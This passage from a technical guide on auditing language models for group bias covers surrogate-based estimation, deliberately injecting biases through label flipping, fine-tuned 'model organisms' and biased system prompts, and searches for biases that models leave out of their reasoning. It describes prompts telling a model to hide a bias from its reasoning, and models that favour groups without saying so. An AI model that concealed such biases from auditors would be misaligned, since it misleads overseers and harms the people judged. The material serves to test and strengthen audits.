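The interval can miss the true gap for two reasons. First, GPT-4.1-mini isn't a BERT model, so possibly no surrogate scores the pool as it does. In Yan and Zhang's method, the audited model belongs to the family that the auditor searches, so the true gap can't lie outside the interval. Second, the search for the two extremes is incomplete. If the auditor has queried 2% of each stratum, about 96% of the pairs contain two unqueried texts, and a family that could give those texts any scores would allow AUC gaps from below −0.9 to above 0.9. BERT is probably flexible enough to come close to that range. BAFA's intervals are much narrower because training stops after a few passes, when the surrogates still treat similar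 texts alike. Treating similar texts alike makes the estimate good, but it also keeps the ends of the interval from reaching the true extremes.

The team's tuning experiments support this reading. Increasing only the number of training passes for BAFA-BO from eight to ten raised the average final interval width from 0.009 to 0.139. With eight passes, the estimate was off by 0.022 on average, almost five times half the average interval width, so the true gap must often have been outside the interval.

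This affects when to stop, because the published query counts come from comparing each estimate with the true gap, which a real auditor doesn't know. An auditor would have to stop when the interval became narrow enough, as step 3 describes, but Hartmann and colleagues switched this rule off and ran all 75 rounds. Their experiments show how quickly BAFA's estimate gets close to the true gap, but they don't test how often an auditor would be right to stop. The query counts are also generous because they record when the error first falls below the target, and it can rise again. On CivilComments, the mean error first fell below 0.02 at 144 queries but was back at 0.020 at 250.

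An auditor who uses BAFA should set aside part of the budget for a balanced random sample and calculate an ordinary confidence interval from it. The interval will be wide, extending about 0.05 on either side with 1,000 texts and AUCs near 0.9, but it doesn't depend on the surrogates. If BAFA's estimate falls well outside it, the surrogates are probably wrong.

### What BAFA costs

BAFA needs the group and the ground-truth label of every text in the pool, because the auditor calculates each surrogate's AUC gap on texts the audited model hasn't scored. With a public dataset, the labels are free. For a new collection of comments, people would have to label thousands of texts to save a few thousand queries, and a careful human label usually costs far more than a query. An auditor who draws a stratified sample instead needs group information for the pool but only has to label the sampled texts,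 unless the auditor also stratifies by label.

Training the surrogates takes graphics processor (GPU) time, and the team used 828 GPU-hours for 196 runs. A complete run on the biographies averaged 5.7 hours with disagreement and 7.7 with BAFA-BO. Runs averaged between 17 and 40 seconds per query. At the average rate for CivilComments, the 144 queries needed to reach the target take about 1.6 hours. A service that answers one request per second could process all 5,956 queries of the stratified baseline in about the same time. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the computing time required conflicts with their aim of helping auditors who have few resources. They suggest retraining the surrogates less often and starting each round from the previous round's surrogates.

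BAFA's advantage is therefore greatest when queries are scarce and labels are plentiful, for instance when a platform allows outsiders only a few hundred requests. If the auditor can make several thousand queries, a balanced stratified sample is simpler, and its confidence interval has a known meaning. An auditor who can query the whole pool has no reason to sample from it.

Choosing the settings is a further obstacle. In the tuning experiments, the final error ranged from 0.016 with the chosen batch sizes to 0.087 with the worst alternative. The size of the surrogate mattered less. In a comparison with three seeds, BERT, the smaller DistilBERT and the slightly larger RoBERTa all reached an error of 0.02 within about 200 to 350 queries. These comparisons relied on knowing the true gap, so an outside auditor who wants to check their own settings needs a model whose gap is already known.

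## Injecting a known bias through training or prompting

When an audit finds no gap, the model may be fair or the audit may be too weak to detect one. An auditor can test the audit by running it on a model they have deliberately biased. If the audit misses an injected AUC gap of 0.05, its failure to find a gap in a commercial model is very weak evidence against a gap of that size. The auditor should also audit a copy of the model without the injected bias, because an audit that reports bias everywhere would appear to succeed on the biased copy.

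An auditor can inject a bias by corrupting the labels a model learns from, training it on biased answers, or giving it a biased prompt. The injected bias should be about as large as the gaps the auditor hopes to detect. In the tests of BAFA, the biased HateBERT classifier, which had an AUC gap of about 0.14, was a much easier case than GPT-4.1-mini.

### Flipping training labels

HateBERT is a version of BERT further trained on abusive English. Hartmann and colleagues trained it to rate toxicity using the Social Bias Inference Corpus, after randomly flipping some of the corpus's labels, with a much higher probability for posts about Black people than for posts about white people. They then tested the classifier on CivilComments, whose labels they left unchanged.

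The labels in the audit pool must stay correct. If the auditor flipped them along with the training labels, a model that had learned the flips would look accurate. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) likewise injects bias into the training data but not the test data.

The paper by Hartmann and colleagues does not state the two flip probabilities, although the team logged them with the experiment's settings. It also reports the result inconsistently, giving a gap of about 0.14 for each pair of groups in one passage and a range from 0.01 to 0.14 in a table. Anyone who reuses the model would have to measure the gap for their own pair of groups even if they knew the flip probabilities.

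### Why the flip rate doesn't determine the AUC gap

Annotators disagree about some comments, so let η be the probability that an annotator would call a given comment toxic. Suppose the auditor flips each label in one group with probability p. A comment then carries a toxic label if it was toxic and kept its label, or if it was harmless and lost it:

P(toxic label after flipping) = (1 − p) × η + p × (1 − η) = (1 − 2p) × η + p

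An ideal learner, with unlimited data and able to represent any pattern, would give each comment exactly this score. If p is below one half, 1 − 2p is positive, so a comment with a higher η still gets a higher score. Every pair within the group keeps its order, so the group's AUC doesn't change.

Flipping labels in only one direction doesn't change it either. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a general formula that covers this case. If toxic labels flip with probability a and harmless ones with probability b, the ideal score is

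(1 − a) × η + b × (1 − η) = (1 − a − b) × η + b

This preserves the order whenever a and b add up to less than 1. The table applies it to three comments.

| Original probability η | 30% of all labels flipped | 50% of toxic labels flipped | 50% of harmless labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The scores fall from top to bottom in every column, so the AUC is the same, but the decisions differ. Flipping half of the toxic labels halves every score, as happened to group C in the earlier example. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would then flag none of these comments. If the auditor had flipped half of the harmless labels instead, the site would flag all three.

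An AUC gap of 0.14 must therefore come from something the formula leaves out, possibly limited data. With 30% of labels flipped, comments at 0.9 and 0.1 are 0.32 apart instead of 0.8, and their labels are more random. By the variance formula for a rate, a learner would need about 16 times as many labels to tell them apart equally well. A classifier with a fixed training set will put more pairs in the wrong order, and how many depends on the model, the amount of data and the length of training.

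Flip rates that vary within a group can also change the ranking. Suppose 40% of labels flip on open insults with an η of 0.9, but none flip on subtler insults with an η of 0.7. The open insults then get an ideal score of 0.58 and rank below the subtler ones, which stay at 0.7. But Menon and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the ranking stays the same if flips are most common among borderline comments, where human annotators tend to make mistakes. An auditor who wants to change the ranking should therefore flip labels on clear cases.

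A classifier also uses the same weights for every group, so corrupted labels for one group can harm another. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) describes a case with image classifiers in which flipping 1% of the labels for female samples lowered the AUC for women from 0.781 to 0.725 and the AUC for men from 0.816 to 0.700. The flips were meant to affect women, but they lowered the AUC for men more and left women with the higher AUC.

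If the flip rate p rises above one half, an ideal learner reverses the group's whole ranking, and an AUC of 0.9 becomes 0.1. Its gap is zero up to that point and then jumps to 0.8. A real classifier changes more gradually, at flip rates that are hard to predict. The practical method is to train several classifiers at different flip rates, measure each one's gap, and keep those whose gaps are the sizes the audit needs.

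#### Biases whose size the auditor can plan

Gaps in scores and flag rates are easier to plan. One recipe in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) sets each label, with probability r, to positive in the protected group and to negative in the other group. By the formula above, the ideal scores are (1 − r) × η + r in the protected group and (1 − r) × η in the other. A comment from the protected group therefore scores r higher than a comment with the same η from the other group, so a rate of 0.2 adds 0.2 to the difference between groups at every level of toxicity.

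*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) instead flips training labels until a chosen share of one group's labels are negative and the same share of the other group's are positive. If that share is 80%, the groups' flag rates in the training labels differ by 60 percentage points, and a classifier that reproduces the labels well will have a similar gap.

An auditor can also delete examples and leave the remaining labels correct. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* removes a fraction of the positive examples from the minority group. If the auditor keeps a quarter of the toxic comments about a group, the odds that a remaining comment is toxic fall to a quarter of what they were, and a comment with an η of 0.5 gets an ideal score of 0.2. The order of comments within the group again stays the same. This resembles a common fault in real data, where a company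 has collected too few examples of one kind. Checking the labels one by one would not reveal the fault, because each label is correct.

### Training a model on biased answers

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to make specific mistakes, whereas randomly flipped labels only make a classifier less reliable for a group. A "model organism" is a model that researchers give a known flaw to test methods for finding it. Each of these models answers multiple-choice medical questions and has one of three biases: giving women a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing weak medication or low doses for Asian patients.

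#### Two sets of questions and two rates

For each bias, the team built a trigger set of questions that mention the group and a counterfactual set of questions about patients outside it. They took the questions from four medical benchmarks. The benchmarks rarely state a patient's race, so the team added "Asian" to the trigger questions and another race, such as "Caucasian", to the counterfactual ones. Few questions offered rheumatoid arthritis as an answer, so they added that option too. For the age and race biases, GPT-5.2 rated how strongly each answer expressed the bias, and the team used the top-rated answer as the biased one.

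Wang and colleagues then measured how often a model chose the biased answer in each set. The rate must be high on the trigger set and low on the counterfactual set, because a model that diagnosed every patient with rheumatoid arthritis would have a high rate on both. The difference between the two rates is a flag rate gap, where "flagged" means the model chose the biased answer.

| | Gender bias | Age bias | Race bias |
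|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Patient is a woman | Patient is 19, 23 or 28 | Patient is Asian |
| Original model, trigger set | 4.4% | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Original model, counterfactual set | 2.4% | 22.8% | 24.4% |
| Required on trigger set | At least 75% | At least 60% | At least 60% |
| Required on counterfactual set | At most 5% | At most 30% | At most 30% |
| Trained models that passed | 59 of 162 | 43 of 279 | 61 of 162 |

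The original model often chose the "biased" treatment for age and race because that treatment was sometimes medically correct. The thresholds therefore had to differ between biases, so passing doesn't mean the same thing for each. A model could pass on age with a gap of 30 points but needed a gap of at least 70 on gender. The rates also count every choice of the biased treatment, including correct ones, so an auditor who wants to measure a performance gap would have to look separately at the questions where that treatment is wrong.

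Each set had only 50 test questions, so a measured rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 14 points either side. Wang and colleagues selected the 163 of 603 models that passed, and some of those close to a threshold probably passed by luck. This imprecision is acceptable for establishing that a bias exists, but an auditor who needs its exact size should measure the selected models again on new questions.

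#### Supervised and preference training

GPT-5.2 wrote 1,500 trigger questions and 500 counterfactual questions to train each bias. The biased answer was medically correct in half of the trigger questions. It was wrong in the other half so that the model had to learn to react to the group instead of just giving the correct answer. Making it wrong every time would have reduced the model's medical accuracy too much. On the counterfactual questions, training rewarded the ordinary answer.

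The team compared two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a target answer, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. Basic DPO worked badly, with an average rate of biased answers on the trigger set of 17% for both age and race, lower than in the original model. At high learning rates, the trained models often repeated a single word or stopped after a few words, and at low rates they hardly learned the bias. For race, 70% of the responses contained no readable answer. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer brought the average rates of biased answers to 63% for age and 65% for race.

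With that term, DPO reduced medical accuracy less than supervised training did. The table gives each method's average medical accuracy as a share of the original model's, for the models that passed.

| Training method | Gender bias | Age bias | Race bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 79% | 74% | 89% |
| DPO | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| DPO, merged with the original | 97% | 92% | 98% |

The cause of DPO's advantage is unclear. Wang and colleagues suspected it came from DPO's built-in penalty for moving away from the original model, but adding such a penalty to supervised training hardly changed medical accuracy.

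Lost accuracy is a problem because it adds mistakes unrelated to the injected bias. If these mistakes affect some groups more than others, they create disparities that the auditor didn't intend. The mistakes can also reveal that someone has tampered with the model, which makes the test easier than a real audit.

#### Adjusting the strength by merging

The last row of the table refers to merging, which averages the weights of the biased and original models:

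merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × biased weights

At q = 1 the model is fully biased, and at q = 0 it is the original. Merging takes no further training, so an auditor can make a series of models from one biased model. The bias doesn't shrink in proportion to q. In one model with the age bias, the trigger rate was 72% at q = 1 and about 75% at q = 0.8 and 0.9. It fell below the required 60% only when q was 0.6 or less. Medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's as q decreased. An auditor who wants a small bias should therefore measure the rates at several values of q, particularly low ones.

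#### Signs that give the bias away

A biased model can also write differently from the original. Wang and colleagues gave a judge model examples of both models' reasoning on school maths problems and asked it which model had written a new piece of reasoning. Mixing ordinary chat data into the training, which other researchers recommend for hiding traces in a model's activations, made the biased models easier to recognise in all six comparisons. In the worst case the judge was right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models had picked up the chat data's formatting. After DPO with one chat dataset, 11.1% of their answers contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original. An outside auditor can see only the text, so mixing in chat data makes the biased model easier to recognise without hiding anything the auditor could otherwise see.

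Earlier model organisms had more obvious faults. One set of models learned to answer questions about buying a car with a single "yes" or "no", and one of these gave no reasons even when asked. Wang and colleagues also trained their models on answers alone, but checked that they could still reason at length. Sometimes the reasoning exposed the bias, as when one model justified the lowest dose for an Asian man by citing genetic differences in metabolism. Auditing agents found the biases more often in models that gave such justifications.

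### Biasing a model with a prompt

An outside auditor can't retrain a commercial model but can usually write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that takes priority over the user's messages. Companies that build products on these models also write system prompts, which their users normally can't see, so a biased system prompt imitates a real way a product can become biased.

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested how information about the user in a system prompt affects model outputs. They used 50 descriptions of people, such as "Christian", "socialist" or "union leader", and six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all since replaced by newer ones. The system prompt named the user's identity in one condition, and the user stated it in a message in another.

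For each identity, the team asked the model to write 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a sentiment classifier scored how negative each text was. They then calculated how much the treatment of a described group depended on the user:

bias for a described group = highest negative score for any user − lowest negative score for any user

The table shows the average bias with the identity in the system prompt minus the average bias with it in the user's message.

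| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |

The system prompt had a larger effect than the user message in five of the six models. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo", but it described them neutrally when the user stated the same identity in a message.

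Neumann and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the identity appeared in the system prompt or the user's message, but the wording differed too. The system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message said only "I am" followed by the identity. The extra instruction could explain much of the effect. An auditor who only wants to create a bias doesn't need to separate the two causes, but the results don't show what would happen if a company merely recorded a user's religion in a system prompt.

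In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants or disaster relief. Within each scenario, the cases differed in only one attribute, and the user's identity should not have affected the ranking. Neumann and colleagues compared each ranking with the one the model gave without any information about the user. For five of the six models, stating the user's identity in the system prompt changed the rankings more than stating it in the user's message did. In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third patients when the statement that the user was Black appeared in the system prompt instead of the user's message.

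The prompts also had obvious side effects. In the transplant example, Gemini switched to imitating African American English. Some models, especially the smaller ones, took on the user's identity and began answers with phrases like "As someone living with a chronic condition". An auditor who read these answers would immediately suspect the prompt, but one who collected only scores would not see these signs.

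#### Ordering a model to treat groups differently

Neumann and colleagues never told a model to treat groups unequally. A direct instruction would be a simpler way to test an audit, but its wording has to suit the metric. Telling a model to add 0.1 to the toxicity score of every comment about Muslims would raise the flag rate but keep those comments in the same order, apart from any ties at the top of the scale, so the AUC gap would stay roughly the same. To create an AUC gap, the prompt would have to make the model judge comments about one group by a worse standard, such as calling them toxic only if they contain a swear word. The model would then miss politely worded insults about that group and rank those comments badly.

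A model instructed to show a bias may refuse, follow the instruction only for some comments, or mention the instruction in its answer. Neumann and colleagues added "Don't refuse to answer the question" to their prompts and still couldn't extract complete rankings in a small number of cases. A prompt's effect may also depend on the material around it. According to *AgentFairBench* (2026), Karvonen and Marks found that prompts against bias reduced disparities in simplified hiring tests but stopped working when the tests included realistic detail. A prompt that creates a bias could be just as sensitive to context, so the auditor should measure its effect using the audit's own texts and answer format.

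### Choosing a method

| Method | Control over the size | What it resembles | What may reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping labels | Needs a new training run for each size; the AUC gap is hard to predict | A company that trained on biased annotations | Unusually poor accuracy for one group, or for several |
| Training on biased answers | Needs many training runs, but merging can then vary the strength | A model that has learned a stereotype as a shortcut | Lost abilities, changed writing style, reasoning that mentions the group |
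| Prompting | Quick to change, but the model may not follow the prompt consistently | A company's hidden instructions | Refusals, a changed tone, answers that repeat the instruction |

If the auditor needs a disparity of an exact size, adding it to answers the model has already given works better than any of these methods. But these methods produce a model that the auditor can query, with a bias that depends on the content of each text, as a natural bias would.

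BAFA's interval was far more reliable for HateBERT, which is closely related to BAFA's surrogate models, than for GPT-4.1-mini. Testing an audit method on a model that resembles its surrogates therefore makes the method look more reliable than it will be on a commercial chat model. Auditors of commercial chat models should also inject the bias into a chat model, either with a prompt or by training an open model.

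### Checking that the bias took hold

The auditor should calculate the injected gap with the same metric the audit uses. One-sided label flips can produce a large gap in true-positive rates but no gap in AUC, so an audit that compared AUCs and found no gap would be correct. If the model can run on the auditor's computer, as HateBERT can, the auditor can score the whole pool without paying for queries.

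To measure how much of the gap the injection caused, the auditor needs a second model trained on the same data with correct labels, using the same settings and random seed. The gap of 0.14 in HateBERT includes any gap the classifier would have had without the injection. The clinical models are compared with the original Llama. A model that barely passed on age has a gap of 30 points, but the original's gap was already 6.8 points, so the training added about 23. If the bias was injected through a prompt, the auditor can compare the results with those from the same model under a neutral prompt.

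Identity-controlled templates show whether the model reacts to the group's name. A classifier trained on flipped labels for posts about Black people might instead have learned to misclassify posts on certain topics or in a certain dialect. The gap in the audit pool would still be real, but swapping group names could fail to reveal its cause, and the auditor would wrongly blame the audit.

Finally, the auditor should count missing answers and measure the gaps for groups that the injection wasn't meant to affect. The image classifiers that lost more accuracy on men than on women would have failed these checks, as would the clinical models that answered with a single repeated word. Repeating the training with several random seeds shows whether the recipe produces the gap consistently or one run produced it by chance.

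## Detecting an injected bias and locating its source

The audits described so far start from two named groups, but an auditor of a commercial product may not know which groups to compare. The product could treat people differently by sex, race, age or religion, or by something few auditors would think to test, such as how formally a person writes. Whoever has to fix a disparity also needs to know whether it comes from the model's training or from the prompt the company added.

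### Searching for the affected group

*Biases in the Blind Spot*, by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, describes an automated search for attributes that change a model's yes-or-no decision but aren't cited in the reasoning it writes before deciding. The search doesn't need a list of suspected groups. The team ran it on decisions about whether to interview job applicants (1,336 CVs), approve loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admit students (1,500 synthetic applications).

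For each task and model, the search has five steps.

1. A program sorts the inputs into ten clusters of similar texts and picks three texts from each. A language model reads these 30 texts, but none of the audited model's answers, and proposes attributes that might sway a biased reader. It also writes instructions for adding each attribute to a text and for removing it.
2. A second language model follows the instructions to rewrite inputs as pairs, such as an application from Christopher Taylor and the same one from Christina Taylor. A third model discards attributes whose pairs also differ in other ways.
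3. The audited model answers the original inputs. If it cites an attribute as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the search drops that attribute.
4. The audited model decides on both versions of 200 inputs, 20 from each cluster. The search drops an attribute if the model cites it in more than 30% of the pairs where the two decisions differ.
5. A statistical test checks whether the changed decisions favour one version. The search reports an attribute if the evidence is already overwhelming and drops it if the chance of ever reaching significance is below 1%. The remaining attributes go into another round with twice as many inputs.

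Step 2 removes many candidates. In the hiring task, the first model proposed 260 attributes. Three were duplicates, and the quality check rejected 167 more, which left 90.

### Counting the decisions that flip

The search uses McNemar's test, which suits paired yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model decides on 200 pairs of CVs, and the two CVs in each pair differ only in the applicant's sex. In 180 pairs it gives both versions the same answer. In 15 it accepts only the woman, and in 5 only the man. The effect size is the difference in acceptance rates, (15 − 5) / 200, or 5 percentage points.

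The test excludes the 180 pairs and uses only the 20 flips. If sex made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to favour the woman or the man, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses split 15 to 5, or more unevenly, about 4.1% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.041.

Some flips are random. The team set the temperature to 0.7 and collected one answer per version, so a model could give different answers to the same CV. Random flips go both ways equally often, so they make a bias harder to detect but don't create one.

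A p-value of 4.1% would be significant if sex were the only attribute tested. But the search tests many attributes, so it divides the 5% threshold by the number of attributes, as an auditor does when comparing several groups. With 80 attributes, the p-value must be below 0.0625%, so the 15 to 5 split is not significant.

If the same pattern continued over all 1,336 CVs, about 100 flips would favour the woman and 33 the man. For counts this large, the auditor can calculate

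z = (100 − 33) / √(100 + 33) = 5.8

which is well above the 3.42 that corresponds to a p-value of 0.000625.

Testing again after every round makes a false positive more likely, so the search starts with a much stricter threshold. The threshold for z is 3.42 divided by the square root of the share of inputs used so far. After 200 of the 1,336 CVs, z must exceed 3.42 / √0.15, or about 8.8. Even if all twenty of twenty flips go the same way, z is only 4.5. The threshold falls to 3.42 once the search has used every input. Stopping early saves about a third of the queries.

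These precautions make small biases hard to find. If a fifth of 1,600 pairs flip and the p-value threshold is 0.001, the search has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.6 percentage points.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025. The table lists the attributes each model favoured without citing them, and the difference in acceptance rates in percentage points. Where several versions of an attribute passed, the table gives the largest difference.

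| Model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Black 3.3 | Good English 3.5, formal tone 3.3, women 2.1 | Minority 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Women 5.0 | Good English 4.8, formal tone 4.4 | Minority 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Women 2.9 | Women 2.8, good English 2.1 | Women 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Black 3.4, women 3.0 | Women 1.7 | Minority 2.9, women 2.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black 3.1 | Women 2.1 | None |
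| QwQ-32B | Black 5.1, Spanish 4.0, women 3.7 | Women 2.2, minority 2.2 | Women 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Women 5.1, Black 3.7 | Minority ethnicity 6.0, minority religion 3.7 | Minority 4.6 |

"Black" and "minority" mostly refer to names associated with those groups. The 52 findings had a median size of 3.1 points, but many overlap. Six of the hiring attributes were different ways of signalling gender. No gender finding favoured men, and no race finding favoured the majority.

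Claude Sonnet 4 justified opposite decisions on two versions of a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564. It rejected the version that described him as Caucasian, citing possible fraud because janitors earn much less. It approved the version that described him as African American, calling the income strong. A single pair could differ by chance. The evidence of bias comes from 1,490 pairs, in which the approval rate was 6 percentage points higher for minority applicants.

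The search reports only biases that the model leaves out of its reasoning, a restriction that an auditor measuring disparities should remove. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, far more than anything in the table, but the search filtered it out because 79% of the model's responses cited it. An applicant who loses an interview this way is affected whether or not the response mentions the reason. Step 3 is a particular problem because it discards attributes before anyone has measured their effect. In admissions, it removed 78% to 87% of the candidate attributes, depending on the model.

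A model that mentions an attribute only to dismiss it still counts as citing it. Grok often noted an applicant's likely ethnicity and then called it irrelevant, so a "none" for Grok may mean only that it wrote about the attribute. An auditor can label each finding with the result of the reasoning check and still keep all the findings.

The strict thresholds also tend to exaggerate the published bias sizes, since a small bias usually passes only when chance has made it look larger. Arcuschin and colleagues call the sizes lower bounds because the thresholds suppress borderline findings, but that only reduces the number of findings. An auditor who wants the true size of a bias should measure it again on new inputs.

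The confidence intervals, by contrast, are probably too wide. Seventeen of the 52 include zero, although every finding passed the strict test. The likely reason is that the team's formula treats the two versions as independent samples. For Claude's preference for minority religions, the published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, while a paired interval calculated from the p-value runs from about 2.2 to 5.2.

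Attributes that the search doesn't report may still matter. A follow-up test on Gemma 3 12B used new pairs for nine hiring attributes, four that the search had reported and five that it hadn't. Willingness to relocate, one of the unreported attributes, changed the acceptance rate by 2.2 to 3.1 points, more on average than any of the reported ones. Repeating the whole search can also reveal biases that a single run misses. In five runs on loans with the same model, the search found a gender bias every time but a bias towards ethnic minorities only twice.

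A further test may also be needed to establish what the model is reacting to. The Spanish result could reflect a preference for applicants who speak several languages, so the team compared four languages on four other models, with 200 pairs for each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to 2.0. This suggests that an ethnic association contributes to the Spanish effect, although Mandarin had a large effect on only one model and the samples were small.

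### Testing the search on injected biases

One test of the search used Gemma 3 27B with system prompts that instructed it to favour some loan applicants. The prompts covered 20 attributes, with a bias in each direction, and each of the 40 biases had a secret and an overt version. The secret version instructed the model to hide the bias from its reasoning, and the overt version instructed it to state the bias openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases, all with the correct direction, and filtered out all 40 overt ones, as intended. The model's decisions also showed a significant bias in the six missed cases, but the reasoning check wrongly marked the attribute as cited.

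This is a fairly easy test. The secret prompts told the model to "always" approve one kind of applicant and reject the other, whereas the biases found in ordinary models changed at most 6% of decisions on balance. The team also took the 20 attributes from the search's own candidate list, so the test doesn't show whether step 1 would have generated them. All 80 prompts contained a bias, so the test doesn't measure the false alarm rate on a neutral model. A harder test would use weak biases chosen by someone who hasn't seen the list, and include some neutral prompts.

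### An agent that questions the model

An auditor can also have an AI agent investigate and choose its own questions. Wang and colleagues did this with the 163 medical models they had trained to have a bias about women, young patients or Asian patients. The agent used the open model Gemma 4 31B. They told the agent that it was examining a medical model that might or might not be biased, but not which group to suspect.

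The agent started with ten of the model's answers: three in which the bias was present, two to questions with the patient's group changed, and five to general questions. The team matched the sets for accuracy so that the agent couldn't find the bias by studying the wrong answers. The agent could then write its own medical questions, with a limit of 15 turns and 40,000 tokens. At the end it described any bias it had found, and a judge model scored the description from 1 to 5 against the true bias. The team averaged the scores from three investigations of each model.

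The agent recovered the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily, which matches how often the models' reasoning revealed each bias.

| Bias | Biased answers whose reasoning used the bias | Average turns used |
|---|---|---|
| Race: low doses for Asian patients | 79% | 3.1 |
| Gender: rheumatoid arthritis for women | 44% | 3.3 |
| Age: aggressive treatment for the young | 9% | 4.1 |

Across the 163 models, the correlation between the agent's score and this percentage was 0.79. Some of that correlation probably reflects other differences between the three biases, so it may overstate how much the reasoning matters among models with the same bias. The explanation is still plausible, because an agent that reads "as the patient is from Asia" next to the lowest dose has little left to infer.

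The agent used an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns, although its instructions encouraged it to use most or all of them. An auditor can notice a reason the model states in a few conversations, but needs more to measure how often the model makes a particular choice. Suppose a model chooses aggressive treatment for 60% of young patients and 30% of older ones, the weakest age bias the team accepted. By the sample-size formula for comparing two rates, about 80 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap, or about 185 if age were one of 90 attributes being tested. The auditor would need a way to classify treatments as aggressive, but wouldn't need the model to explain its choices.

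An agent can therefore recognise an unexpected pattern in a model's explanations, while a paired search can find a bias that the explanations omit. An auditor could let an agent propose attributes and then test each one on several hundred pairs. The agent's findings need such a test in any case, because every model in this experiment was biased, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a bias in an unbiased model.

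#### Adding tools that read the model's internals

Wang and colleagues also let the agent use three tools that require access to the model's internals. Two translate activations into words or labelled features. The third, honesty steering, adds a direction associated with honesty to the activations while the model writes.

All three tools improved recovery of the race bias, which was already the easiest to find. In one case, the readout for a question about an Asian man included "ethnicity", "dosage" and "minimal". The agent then identified the underdosing, which it had described only vaguely without the tool, and its score rose from 3.44 to 4.44.

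On the age bias, steering lowered the average score by 0.21. With one model, the steered answer mentioned lithium, a drug that was not in the question. In one investigation, the agent spent all its remaining effort on a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and it did not test the patient's age in any of the investigations. The score fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

### Whether black-box access is enough

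*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. It calls for white-box access, which covers the model's weights and activations and permission to train it further, and "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the company's internal tests. The paper argues that black-box results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of, and that a system can pass simple discrimination tests while its underlying reasoning remains biased. Black-box access also prevents the auditor from studying components separately, such as a filter that screens the model's answers.

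The algorithm auditor Cathy O'Neil replied in the mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). In her view, an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and the people who fix it should find out where. An auditor paid to do both jobs would have a reason to find problems, particularly fixable ones. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't care what its reasoning looks like.

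O'Neil says that for inputs she uses all the historical data she can get, which show how the system treated actual people. This is a good approach for her own audits, but companies supply those data, sometimes because a regulator insists, and an outsider who can only send queries doesn't have them. Her position therefore supports auditing without access to the model's weights more than auditing with queries alone.

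*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. The invented lithium prescription shows that results from inside a model lack this faithfulness.

The best evidence that a model's internals can reveal a disparity that black-box tests miss comes from Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They asked four open models to rate 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. One black-box test stated the applicant's gender, and another used first names given almost only to women or almost only to men. The white-box test removed the stated gender and pushed the model's activations towards "female" or "male". Negative numbers mean that women received fewer "bad" ratings.

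| Model | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

For Llama, an auditor who only stated the gender would have reported a gap of less than one point, while steering suggested about five. Using names instead recovered most of the difference without access to the model's internals. The comparison with steering therefore showed that stating the gender was a weak black-box test. The columns are only roughly comparable, because the steering figure is the change per unit of steering strength, on a scale derived from the model.

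The names may also signal more than gender. When Cyberey and colleagues added names slightly less strongly associated with one gender, Llama's gap shrank from −4.26 to −1.26. Steering did not always give stable results either. When the legal model Saul-7B decided whether to convict a speaker, steering towards "Black" rather than "white" raised convictions by 19.7 points with one source of steering data and by 4.6 points with another. Stating the speaker's race lowered convictions by 14.7 points.

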